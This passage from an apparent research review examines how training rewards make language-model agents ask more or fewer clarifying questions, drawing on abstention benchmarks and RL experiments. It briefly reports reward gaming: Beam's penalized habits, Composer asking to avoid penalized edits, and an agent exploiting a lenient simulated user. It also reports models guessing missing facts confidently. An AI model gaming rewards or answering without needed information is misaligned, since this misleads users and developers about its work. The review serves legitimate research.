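where yᵢ is the answer that user i expected, ŷᵢ is the answer the model gave, and EM is 1 if they match exactly and 0 otherwise. Suppose three users ask "Who played Annie?" and each has a different film in mind. A direct answer about the 1982 film satisfies one of them and scores 1/3. Asking which film they mean scores 1 if the model then answers all three correctly. If the score is tied, the direct answer wins, which discourages needless questions.

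Zhang and colleagues trained three small models with these labels. The models' F1 score, which measures how well their answers matched those the users expected, was 4 to 5% higher than with standard labels. The models also became 3% more accurate at judging when to ask. So how people or programs rate replies can change how well a model asks, even without tools or long tasks. The experiment doesn't show how much ratings contribute to commercial chat models' reluctance to ask. Still, the preferences of users and raters can explain the low ask rates in Su and Cardie's test without any appeal to agentic training.

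### Training that added questions and then removed them

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a case in which practice with a user made a model ask too many questions. Beam is an open-weight model for coding and agentic work, developed by the AI company Reflection. Reflection trained one version for agentic tasks and another for conversation and safety, then trained the final model to learn from both.

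Training for the conversational version included some tasks, such as customer service, that involved tools and a simulated user. The user didn't always provide all the necessary information at the start, and some tasks explicitly required follow-up questions. After this training, the model also began asking unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations.

Reflection dealt with this by changing the reward for helpfulness. It cut each training conversation down to the user's first message, and a judge model scored Beam's reply by comparing it with a reference reply. Reflection then multiplied that score by two penalties, one for unnecessary content, including follow-up questions, and one for withholding content, including "clarifying instead of answering". With made-up numbers, a reply that asks a question might score 0.75 with the judge but drop to 0.45 after a penalty factor of 0.6, below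 an unpenalized direct answer that scored 0.5.

Reflection reports that the penalties reduced both follow-up questions and clarifications. This is good evidence for part of the view, since a reward based on preferences removed questions that training with a simulated user had added. The simplest version of the training explanation would predict that agentic tasks reduce the number of questions, but here they increased it. Reflection doesn't report whether useful questions declined along with unnecessary ones. With the conversation cut to one message, a grader can't check whether an answer from the user would have helped.

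The need for penalties also makes it less clear that raters dislike questions. Reflection describes the penalized behaviors as common ways of gaming the preference reward. If the judge had already marked down questions heavily, Reflection would have had less reason to penalize them separately. It weighted each penalty by how well the grader's decisions matched human labels, so human judgments influenced the result, but through a rule that Reflection chose to add.

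The report also gives a formula for how a behavior spreads or disappears during reinforcement learning:

dL/dt ≈ 2κη·g·π(1 − π).

Here π is the share of attempts that show the behavior, L is its log-odds, κη is a constant for the training recipe, and g is the average reward for the behavior minus the average for the alternatives, in standard deviations. The formula has the same form as the earlier one for asking, where the difference in reward came from finishing tasks. If g is negative, questions become rarer, whether attempts that ask score lower because they fail a test or because a judge dislikes them. Reflection used its formula to predict and reduce habits such as unnecessary formatting.

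A reward based on real users can also make a model ask more questions. Cursor trains Composer partly on how people respond to its work, and part of the reward depends on the edits it makes. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. If a question gets a reward of 0 and a risky edit gets less than 0 on average, training favors the question even if the answer is useless. Cursor noticed that Composer was editing less and changed the reward, though it still wanted Composer to ask about ambiguous requests.

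### Whether delegation causes fewer questions or follows from them

A user's wishes can lower the ask rate without changing the agent's weights. In *PersonaCUABench* and in Pu and colleagues' test, agents asked much less often when the user told them to act or seemed too busy to answer, though the users in both were simulated.

People may also delegate more because agents have improved. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks Anthropic staff gave it doubled, and the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Staff could have come to trust it more because its work was better, regardless of how they felt about being asked questions.

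Anthropic also found that the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that changes in users' habits or in the product contributed. But these are extreme cases, and turns can get longer for many reasons besides the agent asking fewer questions.

The comparison of new and experienced users doesn't settle the direction either. It covers people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published it in February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have preferred to delegate from the start. A developer could separate the effects by randomly assigning users to versions of an agent that ask more or less often and tracking how much each group delegates.

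Users and agents probably influence each other. Anthropic describes autonomy as "co-constructed" by the model, the user and the product. Evaluation can also reinforce agents' tendency not to ask. Kim and colleagues judge each new agent against the number of messages in a recorded session, and some of their sessions come from *SWE-chat*, where agents rarely asked questions, so an agent that asks more has to save the user other messages or do better work to earn the same score.

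## Whether models stop admitting missing information between training stages

Several comparisons between training stages of the same model measured whether it abstained on single questions, not whether it asked clarifying questions. The results are still relevant because a model that doesn't admit it lacks a fact is unlikely to ask for it.

### One model through every stage

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets that mix answerable and unanswerable questions. It gives the example of a dog owner who asks how much of a drug to give at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight. A second language model classified whether each reply abstained, and its labels matched human labels 88% of the time. Replies counted as abstaining if they said "I don't know", added a caveat, gave a set of alternative answers or asked a clarifying question.

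They ran the test on Tülu 3, a family of open models trained from Llama 3.1, with a public checkpoint for each later stage of training. The table shows how often the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions abstained when they should have, and how often they were right on answerable questions.

| Checkpoint | Abstains, 8B | Abstains, 70B | Correct, 8B | Correct, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44% | 49% | 42% | 50% |
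| After supervised fine-tuning | 43% | 57% | 65% | 70% |
| After preference training | 53% | 67% | 74% | 79% |
| After RLVR | 51% | 66% | 75% | 79% |

The RLVR stage, which used maths problems and instructions that a program can check, lowered average abstention by two points in the smaller model and one in the larger. Kirichenko and colleagues call this a surprising degradation, but the drop is small and was measured on one checkpoint per size with an imperfect judge. Preference training, the stage before, had raised abstention by ten points at both sizes. So it didn't teach the models in this family to hide their ignorance, as it might have if raters simply preferred direct answers. Some of the gain may come from practice on similar questions, because Tülu's training data included part of CoCoNot, a dataset of requests that a model shouldn't simply comply with, and *AbstentionBench* uses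 other questions from CoCoNot.

The results differ from the averages on questions like the dog owner's, where the context lacks a fact that the answer depends on. On these, Tülu's later training made abstention worse than in the base model, and the sharp drop came during supervised fine-tuning, before any reinforcement learning. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning data contained few such questions. A model that imitates thousands of complete answers to complete questions may learn to answer every question.

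Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, tested the 8B checkpoints on 22,267 trivia-style questions and counted the wrong answers to which the model gave a probability of at least 95%. There were 63 in the base model, 258 after supervised fine-tuning, 621 after preference training and 852 after RLVR. The number of near-certain right answers grew too, but more slowly. By their figures, about 4% of the base model's near-certain answers were wrong, rising to 8%, 12% and 13% over the three later stages. RLVR added to the problem, but most of the increase came before it. (The exact multiples are uncertain, since another table in the paper gives 38 such errors for the same base model.)

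They trace part of the increase to the mathematics of direct preference optimization, the method Tülu used for preference training. It widens the margin Δ by which the model favours the preferred reply over the rejected one, compared with a reference model. The pressure to widen it is

β·σ(−βΔ),

where β is a constant and σ is the logistic function. This shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero, so training can keep making a model surer of an answer even if it has no knowledge to support it.

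Preference training thus increased both abstention and confident errors in the same model. The two results are compatible because *AbstentionBench* uses questions that have no definite answer, while the trivia questions had answers and the model was prompted for only a name. In a separate test, telling Llama-3-8B-Instruct to reply "I do not know" when unsure removed only 5.6% of its confident errors and kept only 65.2% of its correct answers. Such an instruction can't help much if a model is equally confident when right and wrong.

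### Reasoning models and the models they came from

*AbstentionBench* is often cited for the claim that training models to reason makes them worse at abstaining, by 24% on average. The figure is a drop of 24 percentage points, averaged over two pairs of models. DeepSeek R1 Distill abstained on 46% of the questions it should have, compared with 66% for Llama 3.3 70B, the model it came from. The other reasoning model, s1.1, abstained on 43%, compared with 71% for Qwen2.5 32B.

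Results from R1 Distill and s1.1 don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek made R1 Distill by distillation, training Llama to imitate the output of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1, though it may have copied behaviors that R1 learned through reinforcement learning. Kirichenko and colleagues describe s1.1 only as a version of Qwen fine-tuned for reasoning, which could also mean imitation.

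DeepSeek-R1 itself is more relevant, because DeepSeek trained it with rewards for correct final answers. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) compared it with DeepSeek-V3, the company's general chat model, on three sets of unanswerable questions. R1 declined to answer less often on all three, at 52% compared with 58%, 64% compared with 72%, and 9% compared with 31%. When R1 declined on the first set, it correctly explained what was missing 89% of the time, slightly more often than V3. The two models differ in more than one stage of training, though, and not all reasoning models show a large drop. In *AbstentionBench*, OpenAI's o1 abstained on 66% of unanswerable questions and GPT-4o on 69%.

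*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and instruction-tuned versions of models from six families. The prompt warned that information might be missing and told the models to abstain if it was. Even so, the reasoning models were worse at abstaining than at answering, while the reverse was true of the instruction-tuned models. Tsvilodub and colleagues attribute the difference to reasoning fine-tuning, but one of the six reasoning models is a smaller R1 Distill, so this comparison also mixes the effects of imitation and reinforcement learning.

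Reasoning models often identify what is missing and answer anyway. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that the models needed at most about a quarter of their reasoning to identify the gap. In one example, Kirichenko and colleagues asked s1.1 how fast a ladder was sliding down a wall, but removed the description of the ladder from the problem. The model wrote several times that it didn't know the ladder's length. It then tried lengths of 5 and 6 metres, worked backwards from the multiple-choice options, and answered 6√2 metres per second without a caveat.

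When Kirichenko and colleagues raised s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy on answerable maths questions improved, but its abstention stayed flat or got worse. Both reasoning models and ordinary ones abstained more when a system prompt listed the situations calling for abstention and told them to ask for clarification when a question was underspecified. They didn't reliably abstain without such a prompt.

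### Reinforcement learning on solvable problems

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, ran the reinforcement learning themselves, which makes their evidence on cause and effect much stronger. They trained four small models on about 40,000 competition maths problems, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Every problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. The reward was

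r = 1 if k·c = 1, and r = 0 otherwise.

Here k is 1 for a solvable problem and −1 for an unanswerable one, while c is 1 for a correct answer, −1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. In standard training every problem is solvable, so "I don't know" always earns 0, the same as a wrong answer. Even a guess with a 5% chance of being right is better, because its expected reward is 0.05. An agent trained with no user to answer its questions has the same incentive to guess rather than ask.

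After this training, all four models refused unanswerable questions less often. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate on one set of unanswerable word problems fell from 30% to 8%. On a set that Shi and colleagues built and checked by hand, no model refused more than 2% of the time. One problem gives the average of a set of consecutive whole numbers after one has been erased, and asks for the erased number. Shi and colleagues had deleted the statement that the numbers start at 1, so many answers are possible. A model with standard training assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

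They then repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable versions, for which "I don't know" earned the full reward. The table gives refusal rates on the hand-checked set and the simple average of accuracy on five sets of solvable maths problems:

| Model | Refuses, standard | Refuses, 10% unanswerable | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
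| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 73% | 52.8% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% | 90% | 53.4% | 49.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 75% | 33.8% | 31.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 1% | 49.4% | 47.2% |

Average accuracy fell by two to four points, though the 1.5B model's accuracy fell by ten points on one small set of competition problems.

The three larger models must have learned to tell many unanswerable problems from solvable ones, because they refused most of the unanswerable problems and still solved nearly as many of the others. A model that couldn't tell the two apart and solved half of the solvable ones would earn 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 per problem by answering everything and 0.1 by refusing everything, so training would push it to answer everything.

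The smallest model barely changed when 10% of its training problems were unanswerable, but refused around 90% of the time when 30% were. It may have refused so rarely at first that training had few refusals to reward, and an agent that almost never asks questions would likewise give training few questions to reward. Shi and colleagues mixed in the unanswerable problems from the start, so their results show that this data can keep a model from losing its tendency to refuse, but don't show whether it can repair a model that has already stopped refusing.

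Their measure may exaggerate the decline because it counts only the exact phrase "I don't know" in the answer box, so a model that wrote "cannot be determined" would score zero. The best results outside maths are also hard to interpret. On factual questions, the refusal rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 9% to 99%, but every question in that test was unanswerable, so a model that refused all factual questions would have scored 100%.

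Still, this experiment supports the reward explanation better than any of the stage comparisons do, because the rival explanations don't fit it well. Better guessing can't explain why the models refused less often on problems with no determinate answer. The models were explicitly invited to say "I don't know", and the reward came from an answer key rather than human raters.

### Training models to name what is missing

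An agent that says only "I don't know" leaves the user to work out what it needs. Liang and colleagues therefore trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to say what was missing as well. They first fine-tuned it on 4,600 examples, then used reinforcement learning on maths problems, about 30% of them unanswerable. On an unanswerable problem, the model earned 0.3 for "I don't know" and another 0.7 if a second model agreed that it had correctly identified the gap. On a solvable one, it earned 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for "I don't know". (It also earned a point for following the required format.)

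They compared versions that left out parts of this training:

| Version | Refuses unanswerable | Refuses and names the gap | Refuses answerable | Correct on answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.4% | 0.6% | 18.8% | 48.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 51.9% | 37.0% | 17.3% | 55.4% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 65.1% | 8.5% | 12.5% | 53.3% |
| Both, without unanswerable data | 4.4% | 3.1% | 0.5% | 67.5% |
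| Both, with unanswerable data | 68.1% | 55.1% | 20.4% | 57.2% |

Reinforcement learning alone taught the model to refuse but not to say why. It refused about as often as the fully trained model, but correctly identified the missing information on only 8.5% of unanswerable questions. It needed to see examples before reinforcement learning, probably because it rarely produced a correct explanation by chance. If clarifying questions work the same way, rewarding a model for asking them could produce many vague ones unless it has already seen good examples.

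The version without unanswerable data refused only 4.4% of unanswerable questions. If its supervised examples still included such questions, reinforcement learning on solvable problems erased the model's newly learned habit of refusing them. Otherwise, the model may never have learned to refuse. The reward was also harsher than Shi and colleagues' because answering "I don't know" to a solvable problem lost a point instead of earning nothing, so even a hopeless guess was better.

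This version was also the most accurate on answerable questions, by ten points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would choose it and might not notice that it had almost stopped refusing. The fully trained model refused a fifth of the questions it could have answered. When Liang and colleagues removed the penalty for such refusals, the model refused 82.4% of unanswerable questions but also 36.2% of answerable ones.

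Tsvilodub and colleagues tried to make models act on a gap as soon as they noticed it. Their reward was

r = 0.5 + 0.5·acc − 0.5·(n − k)/n,

where acc is 1 for a correct answer or an appropriate abstention and 0 otherwise, n is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and k is the first sentence that mentions missing information. A model that notices the gap in sentence 5 and abstains after 20 sentences earns 0.625. If it stops after sentence 6, it earns about 0.92.

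They trained four reasoning models with this reward and with two simpler ones, one for accuracy alone and one that added a plain penalty for length. All three rewards increased abstention, so efficient reasoning wasn't necessary for the gain. The paper gives the average gain as 14.7% in one place and 0.175, or 17.5 points, in another. The training data probably mattered more, since about 60% of the questions were unanswerable and even the accuracy reward gave credit for abstaining on them. The new reward did shorten the models' reasoning on unanswerable questions, from 1,261 tokens to 591, and it lowered accuracy on answerable questions by three points. The plain length penalty cut the reasoning to 243 tokens but lowered accuracy by nine points.

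In these results, the same kind of reinforcement learning reduced refusals when every problem had an answer and increased them when enough problems had none. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't always make models less likely to admit that they can't answer.

### From abstaining to asking

None of these experiments measured how often an agent asks its user a question. The *AbstentionBench* judge counts both clarifying questions and caveats as abstention, so its results for Tülu can't show whether the model asked more or less often after further training. Suppose a model abstains on 60 of 100 unanswerable prompts, asking for clarification in 30 cases and adding a caveat in the other 30. If further training leaves it asking in 5 cases and adding a caveat in 55, it still scores 60%.

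Many of the test questions also have no counterpart in an agent's work. For example, a user couldn't tell the model which country will host the 2050 Olympics. The closest match is a question that the user could easily complete, such as when "we" last missed the NCAA tournament. Qwen2.5 32B replied by asking which team the user meant. Liang and colleagues kept only requests whose meaning was clear but which lacked information. This would exclude the request to return one of two shirts, though a vague bug report might qualify.

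Saying "I don't know" less often could also be an improvement in an agent, because it can search its files for the missing fact. Because "I don't know" ends the attempt, Shi and colleagues had to label problems as unanswerable to reward refusals. If a user answers the agent's questions, an outcome reward can reinforce useful ones without such labels.

The effect of the training data does carry over. If "I don't know" never earns a reward, models learn to stop saying it, even when the prompt invites it and no guess could be right. Training that never rewards a question should discourage questions in the same way, at least in models that already ask fairly often. The ladder example probably carries over too, since DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved similarly as an agent in the simulated shop. But the evidence from Tülu suggests that reinforcement learning isn't the only cause, and perhaps not the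 largest. On questions that lacked a necessary fact, abstention had already fallen sharply during supervised fine-tuning, so a test that compared agents only before and after reinforcement learning would miss that part of the decline.

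## What reinforcement learning does when a user can answer

According to the earlier formula, an outcome reward should encourage questions if a user answers them and the answers raise the success rate enough. Several groups have tested this by adding a simulated user to training. Models asked more questions in most of these experiments, but one common type of question became rarer, and asking more didn't always raise the success rate.

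### Task reward alone

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran the most relevant experiment in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*. They trained one open-weight model, Seed-OSS-36B, with several rewards in the same environment. A language model first cut bug reports from an average of 194 words to 11, and search questions from 97 to 18. The agent then had to name the functions that a bug fix would change, or find the answer to a search question in a collection of documents. It could use an ask-user tool to question a simulated user who had the full request. Training used GRPO for 200 steps, with eight attempts at each task.

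The simulated users also had preferences about questions, such as wanting only one at a time. Besides task results, Sun and colleagues scored "proactivity", which depends on how much effort the agent costs the user, and "personalization", which depends on whether its questions suit the user's preferences. These are the results on vague requests:

| Reward in training | Software, task score | Software, proactivity | Search, task score | Search, proactivity |
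|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 38.59 | 43.70 | 18.20 | 37.60 |
| Task only | 56.77 | 42.45 | 25.45 | 39.60 |
| Task and preferences | 53.35 | 37.75 | 23.00 | 44.79 |
| Task and user effort | 55.48 | 87.15 | 26.60 | 47.42 |
| All three | 56.26 | 75.55 | 26.63 | 47.69 |

Sun and colleagues write that models trained only on task success "gradually degrade in proactivity and personalization". The training curve does show a decrease in proactivity, but the final scores barely support that part of the claim, since they fell by 1.25 points on software and rose by 2.00 on search. Personalization fell much more clearly, from 69.07 to 57.43 on software and from 64.76 to 48.21 on search. The personalization score counts only sessions in which the agent asked something, so the drop shows that the questions suited users less, not that the agent asked fewer.

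The proactivity score doesn't measure how often the agent asks, either. The simulated user rates each question by how much effort it takes to answer. Effort is low if the answer is in the original request, medium if the user has to think and then say "I don't know", and high if the user would have to do extra work, such as inspecting the code. A session scores 1 if every question took low effort and 0 otherwise. It also scores 0 if the agent asked nothing and got a vague task wrong, because the user then has to find and correct the mistake. The user doesn't have to do this if the agent guesses right without asking.

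The same score can therefore come from very different behavior. Here is a made-up example with 100 sessions:

| | Sessions with questions | All questions low-effort | Silent sessions | Silent and correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 24 | 50 | 20 | 44 |
| After, asks less | 10 | 5 | 90 | 38 | 43 |
| After, asks more | 90 | 38 | 10 | 5 | 43 |

In the real experiment, the task-only model's results on software improved by 18 points. If its questions had stayed the same, making fewer wrong guesses should have raised its proactivity score. The score stayed flat, which suggests that its questions got worse or rarer, but we can't tell which. Sun and colleagues give ask rates for the model trained with all three rewards but not for this one, so we also can't tell whether task reward alone makes an agent ask less when a user is available.

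*Not Every User Says It All* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer case of task reward discouraging a question. The researchers trained small Qwen3.5 models on customer-service and booking tasks with a simulated customer. In some versions, the software replaced random sentences in the customer's replies with the word "inaudible". On the customer-service tasks, the reward depended only on whether the shop's database was correct at the end.

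When the customer's "yes" to a proposed action went missing, the original 4-billion-parameter model asked again 74% of the time and went ahead 18% of the time. After training with customers whose replies always arrived in full, it went ahead 78% of the time. This is unsurprising given the reward, since asking again takes another turn and rarely changes the database. A simulated customer who requested a return will almost always approve it, although a real customer might have said no.

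The agent was asking for permission, not for information about what the customer wanted. After training with the same kind of reward, it still often asked for information. One version was trained with about 40% of the customer's sentences missing. When it lost a detail such as an order number or address, it asked in 76% of cases, and it eventually got 94% of these details. It often couldn't finish the task without them. Bao and colleagues give no matching figure for the original model, so this doesn't show whether training made such questions more common.

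### Rewarding questions that are easy to answer

The full reward in Sun and colleagues' experiment was

R = R_task + R_effort + R_preference.

R_effort adds 0.05 if all the agent's questions take low effort, and subtracts 0.1 for each medium-effort question and 0.5 for each high-effort one. R_preference adds 0.05 if the agent follows the user's preference and otherwise subtracts a penalty that depends on the preference.

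With this reward, the model went from asking at least one question on 50% of vague software requests to 100%, and from 51% to 85% on vague search requests. It still rarely asked about precise requests, even though only one in 13 of its training prompts was precise, so it had evidently learned to tell the two apart. But they were easy to tell apart. Vague bug reports averaged 11 words and precise ones 194, so an agent could have done well by asking whenever a request was short.

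The penalties kept the number of questions down. In a preliminary test, Sun and colleagues compared versions with and without the parts of R_effort:

| Effort reward | Questions | Good questions | Share good |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty or bonus | 4.65 | 2.39 | 51% |
| Penalty only | 0.81 | 0.72 | 90% |
| Penalty and bonus | 1.10 | 1.02 | 93% |

The penalties removed most of the bad questions, but also more than two-thirds of the good ones. The small bonus brought back some of the good ones. A developer trying to reduce annoying questions could easily reduce useful ones too.

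The version trained without R_effort asked more and more questions that users couldn't answer or could answer only with extra work. Sun and colleagues describe such agents as spamming low-quality questions instead of addressing real obstacles. That version kept the preference reward, which could have produced many of the extra questions, so the increase may not be evidence that task reward encourages questions. Some simulated users wanted at least three questions, and the penalty for asking them none was three points. Training set negative totals to zero, so even a perfect result then earned nothing. Other users wanted no questions, and asking them one also reduced the reward to zero.

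The improvement carried over to a harder task. The model had trained only on finding the right functions, but Sun and colleagues also had it repair the code for 100 vague bug reports. Its success rate rose from 29% to about 36%, and it went from asking 0.1 questions per task to asking 1.8. On the precise versions of the reports, its success rate fell from 56% to about 53%.

In a follow-up study, 33 people with programming experience worked with one of three agents on each of 100 bug reports. The trained model asked questions in 98% of sessions, compared with 35% for the baselines, and participants considered the number of questions about right 79% of the time. They rated the trained model 3.75 overall, higher than the original model's 3.45 and close to GPT-5's 3.79. Despite the higher rating, it resolved only 71% of the issues, barely more than the original model's 70% and well below GPT-5's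 85%.

Participants could see the full bug report and the correct fix, so they could answer more questions than most people who report bugs. But some still complained about generic or excessive questions, and about an agent that kept repeating itself when they couldn't supply a detail. The trained model also asked more high-effort questions than the baselines, despite the penalties. Sun and colleagues attribute this partly to differences in what simulated and real users find burdensome.

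### Training agents to find what is missing

On *HIL-BENCH*, an agent has to resolve every blocker to succeed, which makes the results easier to interpret. The table shows how often models passed in at least one of three attempts, either with all the missing information supplied or with a tool for requesting it:

| Model | Database, information supplied | Database, has to ask | Software, information supplied | Software, has to ask |
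|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

The agents could do most of this work once they had the missing information. They struggled to recognize what to ask for, which usually required exploring first. When Trinh and colleagues prevented Claude Opus 4.6 from inspecting the database, the share of blockers it resolved fell from 61% to 11%. An agent that asks all its questions before starting would miss most of these blockers.

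At least one newer model became much better than its predecessor at asking for what it needed. GPT-5.5 resolved 55% of the blockers and passed 32% of the software tasks, while GPT-5.4 resolved 27% and passed 1%. Claude Opus 4.7 resolved the same share of blockers as Opus 4.6, though it passed more software tasks (15% compared with 9%). These comparisons can't isolate the effect of training.

Trinh and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to improve this skill in Qwen3 32B. Ask-F1 itself gives little guidance during a task, so they split it into a reward for each question and a reward at the end:

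R = 0.3 × (useful questions) − 0.1 × (useless questions) + (blockers found ÷ all blockers).

A question is useful if it targets a blocker and useless if it is irrelevant or asks about a blocker already resolved. The formula doesn't include whether the model finishes the task. Trinh and colleagues trained the model separately on 120 database tasks and 120 software tasks, and tested it on 30 others of each type. Precision, recall and the pass rate all improved. Training on either type of task also improved the model's questions on the other type, though by less. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general ability to recognize when it can't resolve a gap alone.

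This reward favors asking questions. In a task with four blockers, a question that uncovers a new one adds 0.3 for the question and 0.25 for the blocker, while a useless question subtracts only 0.1. Asking therefore raises the expected reward whenever the chance of uncovering a new blocker is above about 15%. It is encouraging that precision improved anyway, since much less careful questioning could still have raised the reward.

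But every training task contained blockers, so the agent never had to learn to proceed without asking when a request was complete. Some of the transfer between domains could come from learning that tasks in this format always contain blockers. Learning that wouldn't help the agent choose which questions to ask, so it can't easily explain the gain in precision. Tests on complete tasks would show whether the model had also learned to ask needless questions.

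### When more questions don't help

Bao and colleagues provide the best evidence against simply making agents ask more. On booking tasks with 40% of the customer's sentences missing, they warned the agent that replies might be incomplete and told it to have the customer repeat them before using the booking system. The agent asked five times as often after an incomplete reply, but its success rate rose only 1.9 points for the original model and fell 1.2 points for a trained one. Neither change was distinguishable from noise.

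To find out why, they took 150 conversations at a point where a reply seemed to have lost an important detail, and continued each one in several ways. Restoring the lost text raised the average reward by 11.0 points. Asking the customer to repeat it once, at that point, recovered 41% of this gain. Asking after every incomplete reply recovered only 12%, perhaps because the extra requests used up turns that the agent needed for the booking. (An audit found labelling errors in 45 of the conversations. In the other 105, asking once recovered 25% of the gain.)

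Telling the agent which booking details were missing recovered only 14%, so even when the agent knew about missing details, it often failed to do anything useful about them.

A small bonus for the right behavior didn't work either. Bao and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 40 more steps, adding 0.1 to the reward for any attempt to repair a gap, such as asking for missing information. In another version, the agent got the bonus only if it recovered a lost detail. Neither bonus made repairs more common or changed success on 100 new tasks.

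GRPO learns only from differences in reward between attempts at the same task, and the bonuses rarely created any. The bonus for any repair gave a different signal from the task reward in 6.6% of groups of attempts, and the stricter bonus did so in 1.9%. Over a third of the bonuses for repairs went to routine questions at the start of a conversation. Trinh and colleagues rewarded their agent only for questions and blockers, so their reward had far more influence on what the agent learned than these bonuses did.

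More practice with incomplete replies didn't help much. It gave the model plenty of reasons to ask questions, but the model didn't learn which missing details mattered. When 40% of the customer's sentences were missing, the 4-billion-parameter model succeeded on 74.8% of bookings if it had trained under those conditions and on 74.6% if it had trained with complete replies.

One problem is that GRPO gives every turn in an attempt the same credit. If the agent asks for a missing date and later repeats a failed search, both turns get the same score, based on the final result. Bao and colleagues therefore had the agent write down, before each action, what the task needed and what was missing. Their method then compared turns from different attempts that had reached the same situation. Suppose three attempts reach the same point in a restaurant booking without knowing the day. Two ask for the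 day and succeed, while the third tries to book without it and fails. In the failed attempt, the decision to book gets a worse score than the other turns.

A 2-billion-parameter model trained this way succeeded on 76.8% of bookings with 40% of sentences missing, compared with 72.0% for ordinary GRPO. It also asked more questions than a GRPO model from the same starting point. The improvement depended on first fine-tuning the model on 33 of its own successful conversations. Without that step, the new method reached 67.1%, less than GRPO.

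These results apply less directly to vague requests. The customer's opening message always arrived in full, and the word "inaudible" showed the agent exactly where a reply was incomplete. When a user forgets to mention the day, there is no such marker, so an agent might need more encouragement to look for gaps and better judgment about which ones matter.

### Other ways to reward a question

A reward for questions doesn't have to depend on whether the agent finishes the task. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained CLARITI, a small model that writes questions about bug reports before a separate coding agent starts work. Using the coding agent's success as the reward would have required a full run of up to 30 steps for every set of questions. They instead averaged four scores, which checked that

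- the report didn't already contain the answers,
- the questions were specific to the report and didn't overlap,
- the user could answer them, and
- the answers would supply information that tends to matter for success, such as error messages.

The coding agent solved 22.4% of 250 vague reports without any questions, 36.8% with CLARITI's questions and 41.6% with the full reports. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues left out the score for whether users could answer, success fell to 24.4%. The model still asked 2.5 questions per report, so it burdened users with questions that raised success by only 2 percentage points over asking none.

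*SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) also left task success out of the reward. It rewarded a model for writing clarifying questions in the required format and for the quality of those questions, as judged by another language model. Success on simulated bookings rose from 25.6% to 46.2%, and conversations shortened from 8.1 to 5.8 turns. Acikgoz and colleagues acknowledge that the reward does not penalize unnecessary questions, which could cause trouble in other settings. Reinforcement learning may not have been necessary, because preference training on conversations with and without clarifying questions reached 45.7% success.

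An outcome reward can also teach good questions if training makes sure that the model asks some. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to interview a simulated user about a picture and then describe it for an image generator. They removed k details from a full description, required the model to ask k questions, and set the reward to

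r = (hidden details in the final description) ÷ k.

Every attempt contained questions, so training could compare good ones with bad ones from the start. The share of hidden details that the model recovered rose from 27.7% to 78.2%. When it could not ask questions, it recovered 14.8% before training and 13.6% after, so it had learned to ask better questions rather than guess better.

Training never let the model decide whether to ask. When Pranav M R and colleagues later gave it that choice, it asked more often than the original model, which rarely asked, but it often stopped too soon. It recovered fewer details than when it had to ask about as many questions as there were missing details. In a study with 76 people, the trained model produced closer matches to a target image than the original did, and it did so after fewer answers, an average of 2.8 compared with 4.9. Both models kept asking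 until the person stopped them, so the study tested the quality of their questions, not their tendency to ask.

The simulated user also affects how often an agent learns to ask. In preliminary experiments for *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, the agent earned a reward for the information each question produced. The simulated user was so cooperative that it revealed the next part of the request when asked, "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?" The agent soon learned to repeat such questions, which earned high rewards in training but failed when the agent needed precise details, so the researchers switched to a stricter simulated user for training. A high ask rate after training can therefore reflect a weakness in the simulator rather than better judgment.

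### What determines whether asking rises or falls

Adding a user to training doesn't guarantee that an agent will ask more questions. The agent learns to ask if questions raise its reward, through either better results or a bonus for asking, and if enough of its attempts include questions for training to compare them with attempts that don't. Asking for a missing order number raises the reward because the agent often can't complete a return without it, but asking for the customer's permission doesn't, because the database used to score the agent can be correct without it.

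The mix of training tasks also matters. Trinh and colleagues trained only on tasks with blockers, and Pranav M R and colleagues hid at least one detail from every request. Sun and colleagues included some precise requests, but 12 of every 13 were vague. An agent can do well in such environments by asking almost every time, and this habit may spread to requests that don't need it. Practice with a simulated user, for example, made Beam ask needless questions in ordinary conversations. If nearly every training task included all the necessary details, the same penalties for burdensome questions could teach an agent to rarely ask.

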